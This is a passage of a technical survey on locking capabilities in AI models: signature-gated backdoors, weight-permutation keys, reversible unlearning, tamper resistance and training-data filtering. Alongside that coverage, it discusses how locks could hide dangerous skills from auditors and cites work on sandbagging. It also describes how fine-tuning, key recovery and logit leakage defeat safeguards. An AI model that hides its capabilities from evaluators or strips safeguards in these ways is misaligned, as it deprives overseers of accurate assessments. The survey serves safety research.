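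They also designed a way to trace leaks, which is not possible with shared passwords. In a simulation with 100 users, each user's copy of the model gave its own secret set of labels to 100 test images. Each copy matched its own user's labels perfectly. It matched other users' labels an average of 10% of the time for CIFAR-10 (at most 23%) and 0.1% for ImageNet (at most 2%). An owner who finds a leaked copy can therefore tell whose it was, as long as the leaker left the tracking software attached.

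### Getting past the check without a signature

That condition reflects the main limit of every signature lock, which is that the locked capability is still present in the system's files. In Ngo and colleagues' system, the program that interferes with the classifier's output is separate from the classifier, so an adversary who has the files can run the complete, working classifier alone. Writing the check into the weights would make it harder to find and remove, but the capability would still be in the same file.

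Goldwasser and colleagues showed that most natural versions of their signature check survive further training, which may seem to help. Without a valid signature, the check always gives the same result, so gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it. They also proved that any network has an equivalent that gradient descent does not change at all. The equivalent has one more layer and is larger only by a constant factor.

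A lock, though, must keep the capability out of reach, and fine-tuning could bring it out in the rest of the network while leaving the signature check intact. The stronger theorem would block gradient descent on the network as delivered, but an adversary who holds the weights can edit the network first.

Ngo and colleagues admit that their watermark does not stop distillation, and they suggest limiting queries or adding authentication. Authentication keeps people without a key from getting the real answers, but a customer with a valid key can still use those answers for distillation. The verifier also accepts signatures made with a stolen key, a risk that a threshold scheme would reduce.

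Unforgeability is an assumption, and recent findings have made the choice of scheme more important. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, so it is unclear whether older signature schemes such as Ed25519 are among them. They said that the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. These include ML-DSA, the successor to the Dilithium scheme that Ngo and colleagues used for authentication.

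Anthropic has also reported a new quantum attack on the family of lattice problems behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even against the smallest version of ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks that were already infeasible. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises designers to make signature schemes easy to replace. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards. Developers can follow the panel's advice for a hosted service but not for a downloaded model, which keeps the scheme it came with.

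### Locks that auditors cannot see

The main objection to signature locks is that they can hide dangerous capabilities from outside testers. Suppose a model h has no skill in virology, and h′ behaves identically except that it gives an expert answer when a virology question arrives with a valid signature. The proof of undetectability holds whatever the model does after accepting a signature, so no amount of prompting would let an outside tester distinguish the two. The tester would wrongly conclude that h′ lacks the skill.

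Developers use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when their safety plans require stronger measures. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that a model that hides its capabilities undermines these decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor.

A developer need not keep the lock secret, and an honest one can sign an auditor's test questions so that the auditor sees the model's real ability. This works for locks the developer declares. But if the model also contained a second public key, and the developer secretly held the matching private key, prompting would reveal no more about this second lock than about the first.

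Auditors who hold the weights have a better chance of finding the locked skill. The signature version has no proof that it stays hidden from them, and fine-tuning might expose the skill, as it did with password locks. Triggers that a developer trains in by example are weaker still. Kaneko trained models to respond only when an input contained every string in a secret set of one to ten, then used an existing search method to propose likely triggers from the weights. Labels obtained this way were good enough to reconstruct the check for up to eight strings, though most attempts failed at ten. However, the white-box constructions suggest that full access may not always be enough.

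Another response is to disable hidden triggers without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that averages a model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of an input. It works only if the alterations are larger than the change that sets off the trigger, but larger alterations make the model less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later proved that a defender with black-box access can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the properties of the task's correct answers. Such methods could protect the bank in the loan example, but they are less useful to an auditor of dangerous capabilities, because disabling a trigger does not reveal what it would have unlocked.

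## Secret keys that rearrange a model's weights

Password and signature locks leave the protected skill working inside the model's files. Another approach is to publish the weights in an arrangement where the skill doesn't work until someone moves some of them to the right positions. El Feghali and colleagues built such a lock and called the result a Tiered Language Model. The published file runs as an ordinary language model. A user with the key swaps the positions of about 5% of the weights, without changing their values, to get a different model with extra abilities.

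### A network hidden inside another

The technique began as a way to smuggle models. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, imagined an industrial spy who hides a company's secret model inside a harmless one that is about to go public. Their method, TrojanNet, trains one set of weights to do two jobs. In their published order, the weights form a network h that performs a public task. A secret permutation π, which reorders the weights within each layer, turns them into a network h_π that performs a secret task. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

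L = L_public(h) + L_secret(h_π)

Guo and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, on four standard image datasets. The network scored 94.45% on CIFAR-10 when trained on that task alone, and 94.33% when its weights also contained a hidden classifier for CIFAR-100. The hidden classifier did as well as one with its own network. Even with all four tasks in one set of weights, no score fell by more than about 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that large networks have a lot of spare capacity.

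The spy can pass on a short password that seeds a generator, which then produces the whole permutation. An inspector without the password faces a huge search, since one layer of ResNet-50 has about 10¹⁵²³³⁶ possible orderings. Guo and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permutation makes a given network good at a given task, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But a particular trained network could still be easy to search.

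In one experiment, they took a network trained only on CIFAR-100, with nothing hidden in it, and reordered its weights to match a separately trained CIFAR-10 classifier as closely as possible. The reordered network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, against about 93% for a network trained on that task. A detailed enough permutation can therefore encode a skill by itself, even if the original weights encode none of it.

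### Training two models in one file

El Feghali and colleagues wanted to control access to language models openly rather than smuggle anything. Their key moves whole components instead of single weights. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between words, and a larger number of neurons, which process the information at each word. The key is a list of swaps, each exchanging a head or a neuron with one from a different layer.

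Let S be the weights that the key moves, and R all the others. The public model uses the weights as published, and the keyed model uses them after the swaps. In the first stage of training, both models learn from the same public text. Write E_pub and E_key for their average errors in predicting the next word. Training adjusts the two groups of weights by different rules:

change in S ∝ −∇E_key

change in R ∝ −(½ ∇E_pub + ½ ∇E_key)

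Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which an error rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way. The public model's errors don't affect S, so the public model can improve only by relying more on R. This prepares it for the second stage, in which S changes again.

In that stage, the developer freezes R and trains only S, on the private data, with the swaps in place. Training minimises

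L(S) = E_key(private data) + β · KL(P₀ ‖ P)

where P₀ is the public model's set of predictions on public text before this stage and P is its current set. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, and β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the public model might get worse or pick up some of the private skill, because both models use the same numbers in S.

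The lock covers only what the model learns in the second stage. Both models train on the public text, so if that text contains advanced virology, the public model learns it too. A developer would have to remove the sensitive material from the main training data and then train the model on it separately, using a twentieth of the weights.

To add this lock to an existing model, a developer would have to train the model again from scratch, because a trained component works only in the place where it was trained. El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and its score on general exam questions fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Further training does not fully repair the damage. When they applied a key to an ordinary model with 180 million parameters and trained it on Spanish, its English remained clearly worse than that of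 a model trained with the key from the beginning.

### What the keyed models learned

The team trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text. Models this small can't do anything dangerous, so the team used harmless skills as stand-ins.

In one test, the keyed 650M model was trained on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. Its error on Spanish fell steadily, and its error on English stayed level. The public model's error did not fall on Spanish or rise on English. A test with Portuguese gave similar results.

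Another test used Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, with a larger language model judging the answers. Within 500 training steps, the keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to above 85%, while the public model's fell to about 15%. The final rates add up to roughly 100%, as they would if the judge had compared the two models' answers with each other. If so, the 85% measures only how the keyed model compares with the public one, not how well it follows instructions.

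The strictest test used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The 180M model trained on every ordering of each biography's four sentences. To test recall, the team supplied three of the sentences and had the model complete the fourth. The model recalled everything exactly with the key, while its score without the key stayed at zero throughout training.

In all these tests, the public model seemed to lack the private skill. But El Feghali and colleagues measured only its output and prediction error. They did not train a probe to look for private knowledge in its internal activity, so it is unclear whether the lock would count as a gate or a filter by Vanagas and colleagues' standard.

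### The price and the size of the key

Training both models at every step roughly doubles the computation, but the keyed model can train much less often. When the team included it in only one step out of twenty, the extra computation fell to about 5%, and the keyed model was nearly as good. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error. If both increases apply, training takes about 11% more computation, which is small compared with the computation needed for a separate model for each group of users.

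A key lists positions rather than learned values, so it can be very compact. If a model has N components of one type and the key makes k swaps among them, the number of possible keys is

M = N! / [ (N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k! ]

and a key takes log₂ M bits to write down. For the 650M model, El Feghali and colleagues calculate a minimum of 12.71 KiB. An adapter that learned Spanish about as well would take 11 MiB, over 800 times as much. For a model with 100 billion parameters, they estimate 266 KiB against 1.9 GiB. (Their own key files use a less compact format.) Applying a key took under 4 milliseconds for models of up to a billion parameters, and about 41 milliseconds for one of 30 billion.

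A 13 KiB key is far too small to contain the Spanish language, so nearly all of the keyed model's Spanish ability must be in the published weights. The drawback is that every outsider already has the skill, and the Tiered Language Model's lock depends entirely on nobody finding the right arrangement of the weights. Withholding an adapter avoids this problem because outsiders have no copy of the skill to look for.

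A small key is also easy to leak. As with a password, the developer can't change it after an open release. A user with the key could apply the swaps and publish the rearranged model, which runs without any key.

The design allows several levels of access. One experiment used a 180M-parameter model with three keys, each of which rearranged a different 5% of the weights. The team trained the three levels on German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, adding a penalty to preserve the languages of the lower levels. Each level learned its language and kept the earlier ones, and the public model's English hardly changed.

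The levels are cumulative, so a user at the third level applies all three keys and gets all three languages. This suits an organisation with ranked clearances, and users who pool their keys gain nothing beyond what the highest-ranking of them already had. It is less suitable for separate specialities. If chemistry were the first level and virology the second, a virologist would also get the chemistry capabilities, which violates the principle of least privilege.

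### Attempts to get in without the key

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks by an adversary who had the published weights. The first was fine-tuning, which had undone the password locks. The adversary knew 200 of the 400 biographies and trained the public model on them, hoping it would also recall the other 200. The team ran the same training on an ordinary model and on a tiered model that had not yet been trained on any biographies. All three models soon memorised the 200 biographies they were given, but none recalled anything from the other 200, even after 100 passes through the data.

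This improves on password locks, where fine-tuning on examples from one subject often restored the model's abilities in others. The biography test suggests that a tiered model has no single condition that fine-tuning can remove.

But recalling facts about invented people is very different from having a general skill. One person's salary gives no clue to another's, so training on the first 200 people could not teach a model about the rest. With a skill such as Spanish or designing an experiment, training on some examples does help with others, so the test is whether the locked model learns the skill faster than a model that never had it. El Feghali and colleagues could have run this test on their model with Spanish behind the key, but they report fine-tuning attacks only on the biographies.

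In another attack, the adversary has part of the key. The team applied random portions of it, from 5% upwards, and averaged the results of 100 draws for each size. Recall stayed close to zero until the portion passed 90%, then rose steeply. An adversary who guesses swaps one at a time and checks recall after each guess would therefore see almost no sign of progress. The paper compares this to a cryptographic secret, but the experiment covers only random portions of a key and measures only exact recall of salaries. A broad skill might come back more gradually.

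The remaining attack looks for traces in the weights. Private training changes only S and tends to leave the neurons there with smaller weights than their neighbours. Picking the components with the smallest weights identified the permuted ones with an F1 score of about 54% in the biography model and 52% in the Spanish one. F1 combines the share of picks that are correct with the share of targets found. The two shares are equal here because the team gave the attack the number of components to pick, so slightly more than half of its picks were correct. That is far better than chance, since the key moves only a small part of the model. The same attack did worse on the model with three keys, where its best overall score was 41%.

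An adversary who finds the permuted components does not know which ones to swap with each other. One key that the team timed for a 180M-parameter model swaps 878 pairs of neurons. Those 1,756 neurons can be paired in roughly 2⁸²⁰⁰ ways, too many to try. El Feghali and colleagues still treat the traces as a weakness, because a better attack could combine them with other clues. They have not tested more systematic searches for the permutation or attacks based on the model's internal activity, and they state that their results are not a formal guarantee.

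### How earlier key-locked networks failed

The compact key for the 650M model is about 104,000 bits long, roughly 800 times the 128 bits cryptographers usually want. An earlier key-locked network shows that a long key can provide little security when an adversary has a better attack than guessing.

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, designed the Hardware Protected Neural Network, or HPNN, to stop people from using a published model without a licence. The licence is a chip with a secret key inside. Each bit of the key belongs to one neuron and determines whether the chip reverses the sign of that neuron's input:

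z = (−1)ᵏ (a · x + b)

Here k is the key bit, 0 or 1, x holds the signals from the previous layer, and a and b are learned weights. The network trains with the key in place, so its weights suit only that key. Without the key, accuracy dropped by 73 to 80%. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the lock resisted fine-tuning. An adversary who started from a wrong key needed more computation than training a new model would take. *Deep-Lock* (2020) reported similar robustness for a different key-locked network, in which a wrong key made the classifications random.

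Four years after HPNN appeared, Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered its key in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. They assumed an adversary who has the locked weights and a working chip, and can send inputs to the chip and read the scores it returns, but can't read the key. They locked four kinds of image classifier, each with keys of three lengths, and recovered every bit of the key in all twelve cases. The table shows the results for 128-bit keys.

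| Network | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with random wrong keys | Queries to the chip | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 95.2% | 95.1% | 28,096 | 6 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 98.9% | 98.4% | 18,912 | 24 minutes |

Against the smallest network, the attack needed 156 queries for a 32-bit key, 252 for a 64-bit key and 444 for a 128-bit key, or three more queries for each extra bit. If the adversary could only guess, each extra bit would have doubled the work. Making the key longer hardly helped because the adversary could work it out piece by piece.

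The wrong-key column also shows that a random wrong key lowered the accuracy of the two larger networks by less than one percentage point, probably because 128 altered neurons are a tiny part of such a network. An intruder could therefore have used either network without the correct key. The large drops that Chakraborty and colleagues measured evidently depend on how much of the network the key controls.

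Pasquini (2020) describes a case similar to HPNN in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*. Given full access to a key-based network meant to resist malicious inputs, Pasquini extracted bits of its key "with relatively limited effort".

Locks based on permutations have also failed in systems that let a customer's device run a private language model. The device's ordinary processor does most of the arithmetic on scrambled weights, and a protected part of the chip holds the permutation and unscrambles the results. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues questioned the security of such schemes and proposed a repair, ArrowCloak. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) described a successful attack on ArrowCloak. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues found a weakness common to ArrowCloak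 and several other schemes that permute, rescale or mask weights. They produced working substitutes for the protected models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues relied on the private models being fine-tuned versions of public ones, which meant the scrambled weights still resembled weights anyone could download. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that needed no public model. It exploited a protocol that reused secret values, which allowed an adversary to recover the protected model in full.

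None of these attacks transfers directly to Tiered Language Models. A tiered model does not start from a public one, so an adversary has nothing to compare it with unless the developer publishes a version from before the private training. The adversary who broke HPNN could also query a chip that held the right key, whereas someone who downloads a tiered model sees only the public arrangement. This second protection disappears if an authorized user offers the keyed model as a service, because outsiders could then have both its answers and the locked weights, as Li and colleagues needed for their attack.

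*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging such locks separately on whether an attacker can copy the locked model, recover usable weights, or just keep querying a working device. Copying is no threat to a tiered model, since its developer gives the file away. Whoever runs the keyed version is responsible for controlling queries. The lock itself has to prevent the recovery of usable weights, and the evidence that it does consists of three attacks on a 180-million-parameter model, all devised by the lock's designers. HPNN had also passed its own designers' fine-tuning test.

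## Reversible unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning

A downloaded Tiered Language Model still contains the locked skill, stored in an arrangement that doesn't work. Reversible unlearning aims to remove the skill from the download entirely. The developer alters a trained model until it no longer shows certain knowledge, saves whatever would restore that knowledge, and gives this recovery key only to authorized users.

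Reversible unlearning works as a lock only if the key restores the removed knowledge and the model really lacks that knowledge without the key. Researchers have met the first condition, but the second usually fails because most unlearned models regain the knowledge after a little fine-tuning. Someone who can fine-tune the model can therefore recover the knowledge without the key.

### Deposits and withdrawals

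*Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents LIRF, a method motivated by privacy and copyright. A company might have to switch off what its model learned from disputed images, then switch it back on after settling the dispute. LIRF divides an image classifier into early layers, A₀, and later layers, B. The early layers hold more of what is specific to particular images, so LIRF leaves B unchanged and trains two copies of A₀ for opposite purposes.

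The first copy, A, learns to forget. For each image x from a class to be removed, training minimises

L = CE(B(A(x)), r) − λ · d(A(x), A₀(x))

Here r is a random label, CE is the usual classification error, d measures how far the copy's internal activity has moved from the original's, and λ is a constant. The first term makes the final answer random. The second rewards the copy for processing the image differently, so that the knowledge doesn't remain in the internal activity just before the output. A separate term keeps the predictions for the other classes steady.

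The second copy, D, is the deposit module. LIRF prunes it by discarding its less important filters, which leaves about a fifth as many weights as the whole original network. It then trains D to recognise the removed classes when B is attached. Withdrawal requires no further training and no images:

scores(x) = g(B(A(x))) + g′(B(D(x)))

where g passes on only the scores for the classes that stayed, and g′ only the scores for the classes that left.

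Ye and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and bird species (CUB-200), removing 30% of the classes each time.

| Classes tested | Original accuracy | After deposit | After withdrawal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, removed | 94.6% | 15.0% | 97.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, kept | 93.8% | 93.4% | 94.6% | 10% |
| CUB-200, removed | 48.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 0.5% |
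| CUB-200, kept | 50.3% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 0.5% |

The removed classes came back stronger than before, perhaps because the deposit module had extra training on exactly those images.

The experiment is incomplete evidence for a lock because Ye and colleagues tested for leaks by distillation, not by fine-tuning the unlearned network. A second ResNet-18 trained to imitate that network's internal activity reached 88.8% accuracy on the removed classes, against 95.2% for one trained to imitate the original. The training also included the correct labels, which teach most of the task by themselves, so the test shows only that the unlearned network is a worse teacher than the original. Someone who held its weights could instead fine-tune them on labelled images, starting with the later layers intact and with the general knowledge from the removed images that LIRF deliberately preserves.

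The withdrawal step also relies on a fixed list of classes. A language model produces words, and the same words appear in text about chemistry and cooking, so no list can determine which part of the model should supply the next word.

### Deleting a key to forget a picture

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes machine unlearning via key deletion, or MUNKEY, a method for removing individual training images from image classifiers, for example when a patient withdraws from a clinical study. MUNKEY's keys are index entries, as in a database, rather than secrets, and the method was not built to gate dangerous skills, so it is less like access control than it sounds.

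MUNKEY keeps a memory beside the classifier that stores a key and a value for every training image. The key is a numerical summary of the image, computed by a network that never changes. The value is a short list of numbers that the classifier learns during training to hold details specific to that image. To classify a new image, the system finds the stored keys most similar to it, runs the classifier once with each of their values, and averages the results, giving closer matches more weight. During training, the system sometimes hides the image and sometimes the value so that the classifier can't depend on either alone.

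To forget an image, the operator deletes its entry. This takes almost no time, while the methods Laguna and colleagues compared it with took 106 to 1,941 seconds on CIFAR-10.

They judged success by comparing the model with one retrained without the deleted images, on accuracy for new, kept and deleted images and on how well an attacker could tell whether a deleted image had been in the training data. After the deletion of 10% of CIFAR-10, MUNKEY differed from the retrained model by an average of 0.56 percentage points, against 2.71 for the next best method. But the retrained model still classified 92% of the deleted images correctly, because it had learned from thousands of similar ones. This kind of forgetting leaves the model's skill intact, which suits a patient's privacy but wouldn't help a developer who wants a model that can't answer questions about virology.

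### Recoverable unlearning in language models

Very little published work combines unlearning with planned recovery in a language model. Two methods from late 2026 come close, and they store opposite things in the removable part.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, put the forgetting into an adapter. At chosen layers, the adapter multiplies the model's internal activity by a matrix I + E. The identity matrix I changes nothing, so E does all the work. The method picks the E that minimises

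‖(I + E)H + A‖² + λ‖E‖²

H is the model's activity on the text to be forgotten, and A is activity that would make the model more confident in its original answers. The sum is smallest when the adapted activity is close to −A, the opposite of A. E can act only along directions that other text hardly uses, which limits the damage to the model's handling of that text.

The adapter leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so removing it restores the original model exactly. Anyone who has the files can remove it. A developer could use such an adapter on its own servers and decide which users get the model with it.

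Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, put the dangerous knowledge in the removable part instead. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they used have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

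REX first adds eight new experts to every layer. They start as copies of the experts that the model uses much more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and REX scales down the originals to between 30% and 70% of their strength. During training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, while ordinary text can change only the old ones and is processed with the new ones switched off. The router trains on both kinds of text, with a penalty for sending tokens to the wrong group. The old experts are updated only on ordinary text, and their hazardous knowledge fades over time.

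The developer then removes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining model, which becomes the public version. RMU is a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random direction. The removed experts serve as a recovery key that the developer keeps for authorized users, though the paper's method involves no cryptographic secret.

The public version of Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 32.4% on the hazardous biology questions of WMDP, where random guessing would score 25%. Putting the experts back raised this to 80.8%, close to the original model's 83.2%. The public version scored 77.2% on general exam questions, about five points below the original. Across the three models, much of the loss was in biology and health subjects close to the targeted material.

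The removable experts hold less of the knowledge than those figures suggest. Removing them without the cleanup left the biology score at 62.9%, while applying RMU to the original model, without relocation, lowered it to 41.6%. Most of the public version's apparent ignorance therefore comes from ordinary unlearning, and its value against an adversary depends on how well that unlearning lasts.

### How quickly forgotten knowledge returns

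Two studies from 2024 showed that unlearning often doesn't last. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger gave an attacker some of the facts that a model had supposedly forgotten, then tested the model on other facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Fine-tuning on the first group restored 88% of the models' original accuracy on the test facts. The attacker never supplied those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. El Feghali and colleagues used the same logic in their biography test, and their locked model passed.

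In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked RMU and recovered most of the hazardous capability by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject.

More recent work has confirmed the pattern on newer models and methods. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used six methods to make Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and program code. At its most aggressive setting, one method cut accuracy on that material from 78.9% to 58.2%. A single pass of fine-tuning on the same material then brought accuracy to about 77% for two of the methods, with similar results for the others.

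This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, since the fine-tuning showed the model the text it was supposed to have forgotten. But Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on retained or unrelated text also helped recover the knowledge, though more slowly. They sort forgetting into four kinds, by whether it can be reversed and whether it ruins the model's other abilities. They found that permanent forgetting that does no other harm, which is what a developer wants, is exceptionally hard to achieve. Some aggressive settings made forgetting permanent by wrecking the model. Xu and colleagues report one case that seems to have been permanent without doing other harm.

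In the most recent large comparison, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned REX and several unlearned models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
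| REX, public version fine-tuned directly | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the removable experts in place | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

RMU had lost most of its effect on Qwen3.5 by the end, although the training text contained no biology. Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where REX does far better than any other method. That row describes a developer who puts the experts back, finishes training the model, and removes them again before release. An outsider doesn't have the experts and can only fine-tune the public version, as in the row above. In that row, Qwen3.5 regained about 60% of the lost accuracy with REX and 87% with RMU. The rebound was smaller on cybersecurity questions, and with Gemma 4 both methods finished at 35.7%.

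Relocating the knowledge helps, but an outsider can undo more than half of the protection on Qwen3.5 by fine-tuning it on harmless text. Someone who wanted the knowledge would add text about the subject, which is a harder test.

Some attacks need no training. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that personal details a model has supposedly forgotten still show up in its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next words. Storing the weights with less numerical precision also partly restores forgotten facts on some tests, though it barely works for personal details. *Cascade* (2026) points out that an answer the model no longer gives can remain readable in its internal activity, and a reworded question may bring it out. Vanagas and colleagues' masking gap measures this effect. The *Cascade* method tries to reduce the internal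 trace as well as the output.

One possible explanation is that unlearning suppresses knowledge but removes little of it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that standard methods create an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the knowledge in certain contexts. Fine-tuning would then only need to disable the inhibitor to restore the knowledge. The inhibitor closely resembles the condition that a password lock adds to a model, and it would explain why fine-tuning on unrelated text can restore knowledge of a subject. The paper suggests unlearning the material in stages, each of which creates a separate inhibitor, so that an attacker who disables one still faces the rest.

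Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning methods mostly disturb general-purpose features that hazardous facts share with other knowledge. Later training easily repairs these features. Their method identifies the shared features and excludes them before calculating each weight update. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they report that it lowered accuracy after an attack by over 30 times as much as circuit-breaking did, with a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. The accuracy ratio is less informative than it looks, because circuit-breaking may have lowered accuracy very little.

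If forgetting as durable as that held up in other hands, a recovery key would start to be worth having.

### Training a model to resist retraining

A more direct approach is to expect the attack and prepare the weights for it. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues called the result a self-destructing model, in a 2023 paper of that name. Their training procedure repeatedly plays the part of an adversary who fine-tunes the model for a harmful task, then adjusts the starting weights so that this works badly. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

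L(θ) = L_good(θ) − λ · L_harm(θₖ)

where θₖ are the weights after k steps of simulated attack, L_good is the error on permitted tasks, L_harm is the adversary's remaining error, and λ sets the balance. A low value means that the model is useful now and will still be bad at the harmful task after someone has tried to teach it.

They tried this on a small BERT-type language model. The model became hard to retrain to guess a person's gender from a biography, but remained easy to retrain to identify the person's profession. This showed that the idea could work, though the model was far smaller than any with dangerous skills.

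In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied the approach to modern language models with a method called TAR. They reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing noticeably less fluent, and harmed abilities it was meant to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

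The formula suggests why the results are fragile. Training can simulate only certain attacks for a limited number of steps, and a real adversary can choose a different learning rate, different data or a longer run. Surviving the simulated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would survive others.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, could undo every method of this kind that existed up to 2025. This is a low barrier because, as they point out, anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands at little extra cost.

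*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) combines simulated attacks with a rule that blocks changes likely to disrupt the model's other abilities, and reports better results than earlier methods. Those methods have mostly failed, so outperforming them doesn't establish that the unlearning would withstand a determined attack.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep language models from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than removing it after training. They filtered out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

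The filter has two stages. The first searches each training document for suspicious terms, which a larger language model listed from the 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP. Any document with at least two of those terms went on to a small classifier, which judged whether it was about the unwanted subject. The word search cleared more than 90% of documents, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

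They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. The team kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately and never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

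The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than circuit-broken ones, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. When they also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

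Filtering resists fine-tuning better because it leaves no hidden knowledge to recover. A filtered model has to learn each fact from the attacker's data, so its resistance is about as strong as any lock could provide.

An attacker might still be able to overcome that resistance. The 305 million tokens amount to less than a thousandth of the models' training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, noting that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make and is a fairly harmless substitute for the real material. It is unknown how much the need for such data would slow an attacker.

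The evidence also comes from one subject and from models that were weak for their size. The team stopped increasing the training once an unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions. They suspect that filtering suits precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking skills may be hard to filter out, since they overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

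The drawback of filtering for access control is that it withholds the knowledge from every user. No password, permutation or set of swaps can recover knowledge that the weights never held, so even a vaccine researcher with every permission gets a model without it. To provide that knowledge, the developer would have to train a second model or add the knowledge afterwards in a separate part, and then control access to that model or part.

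O'Brien and colleagues suggest another approach for hosted models: leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and let trusted users connect it to a restricted library. Their filtered models could use such a library, since given a scientific abstract containing the answer, they did well on hazardous biology questions they could not otherwise answer. The lock would then be on the documents, which a developer can protect with ordinary access controls and withdraw at any time.

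In an open-weight model, the ability to use information from the prompt is a weakness, because anyone who finds the right papers can paste them in. Adding circuit-breaking to a model trained on filtered data made it worse at using such passages, but this stopped helping once the attacker also fine-tuned the model. None of the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

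## Removable modules trained to hold one capability

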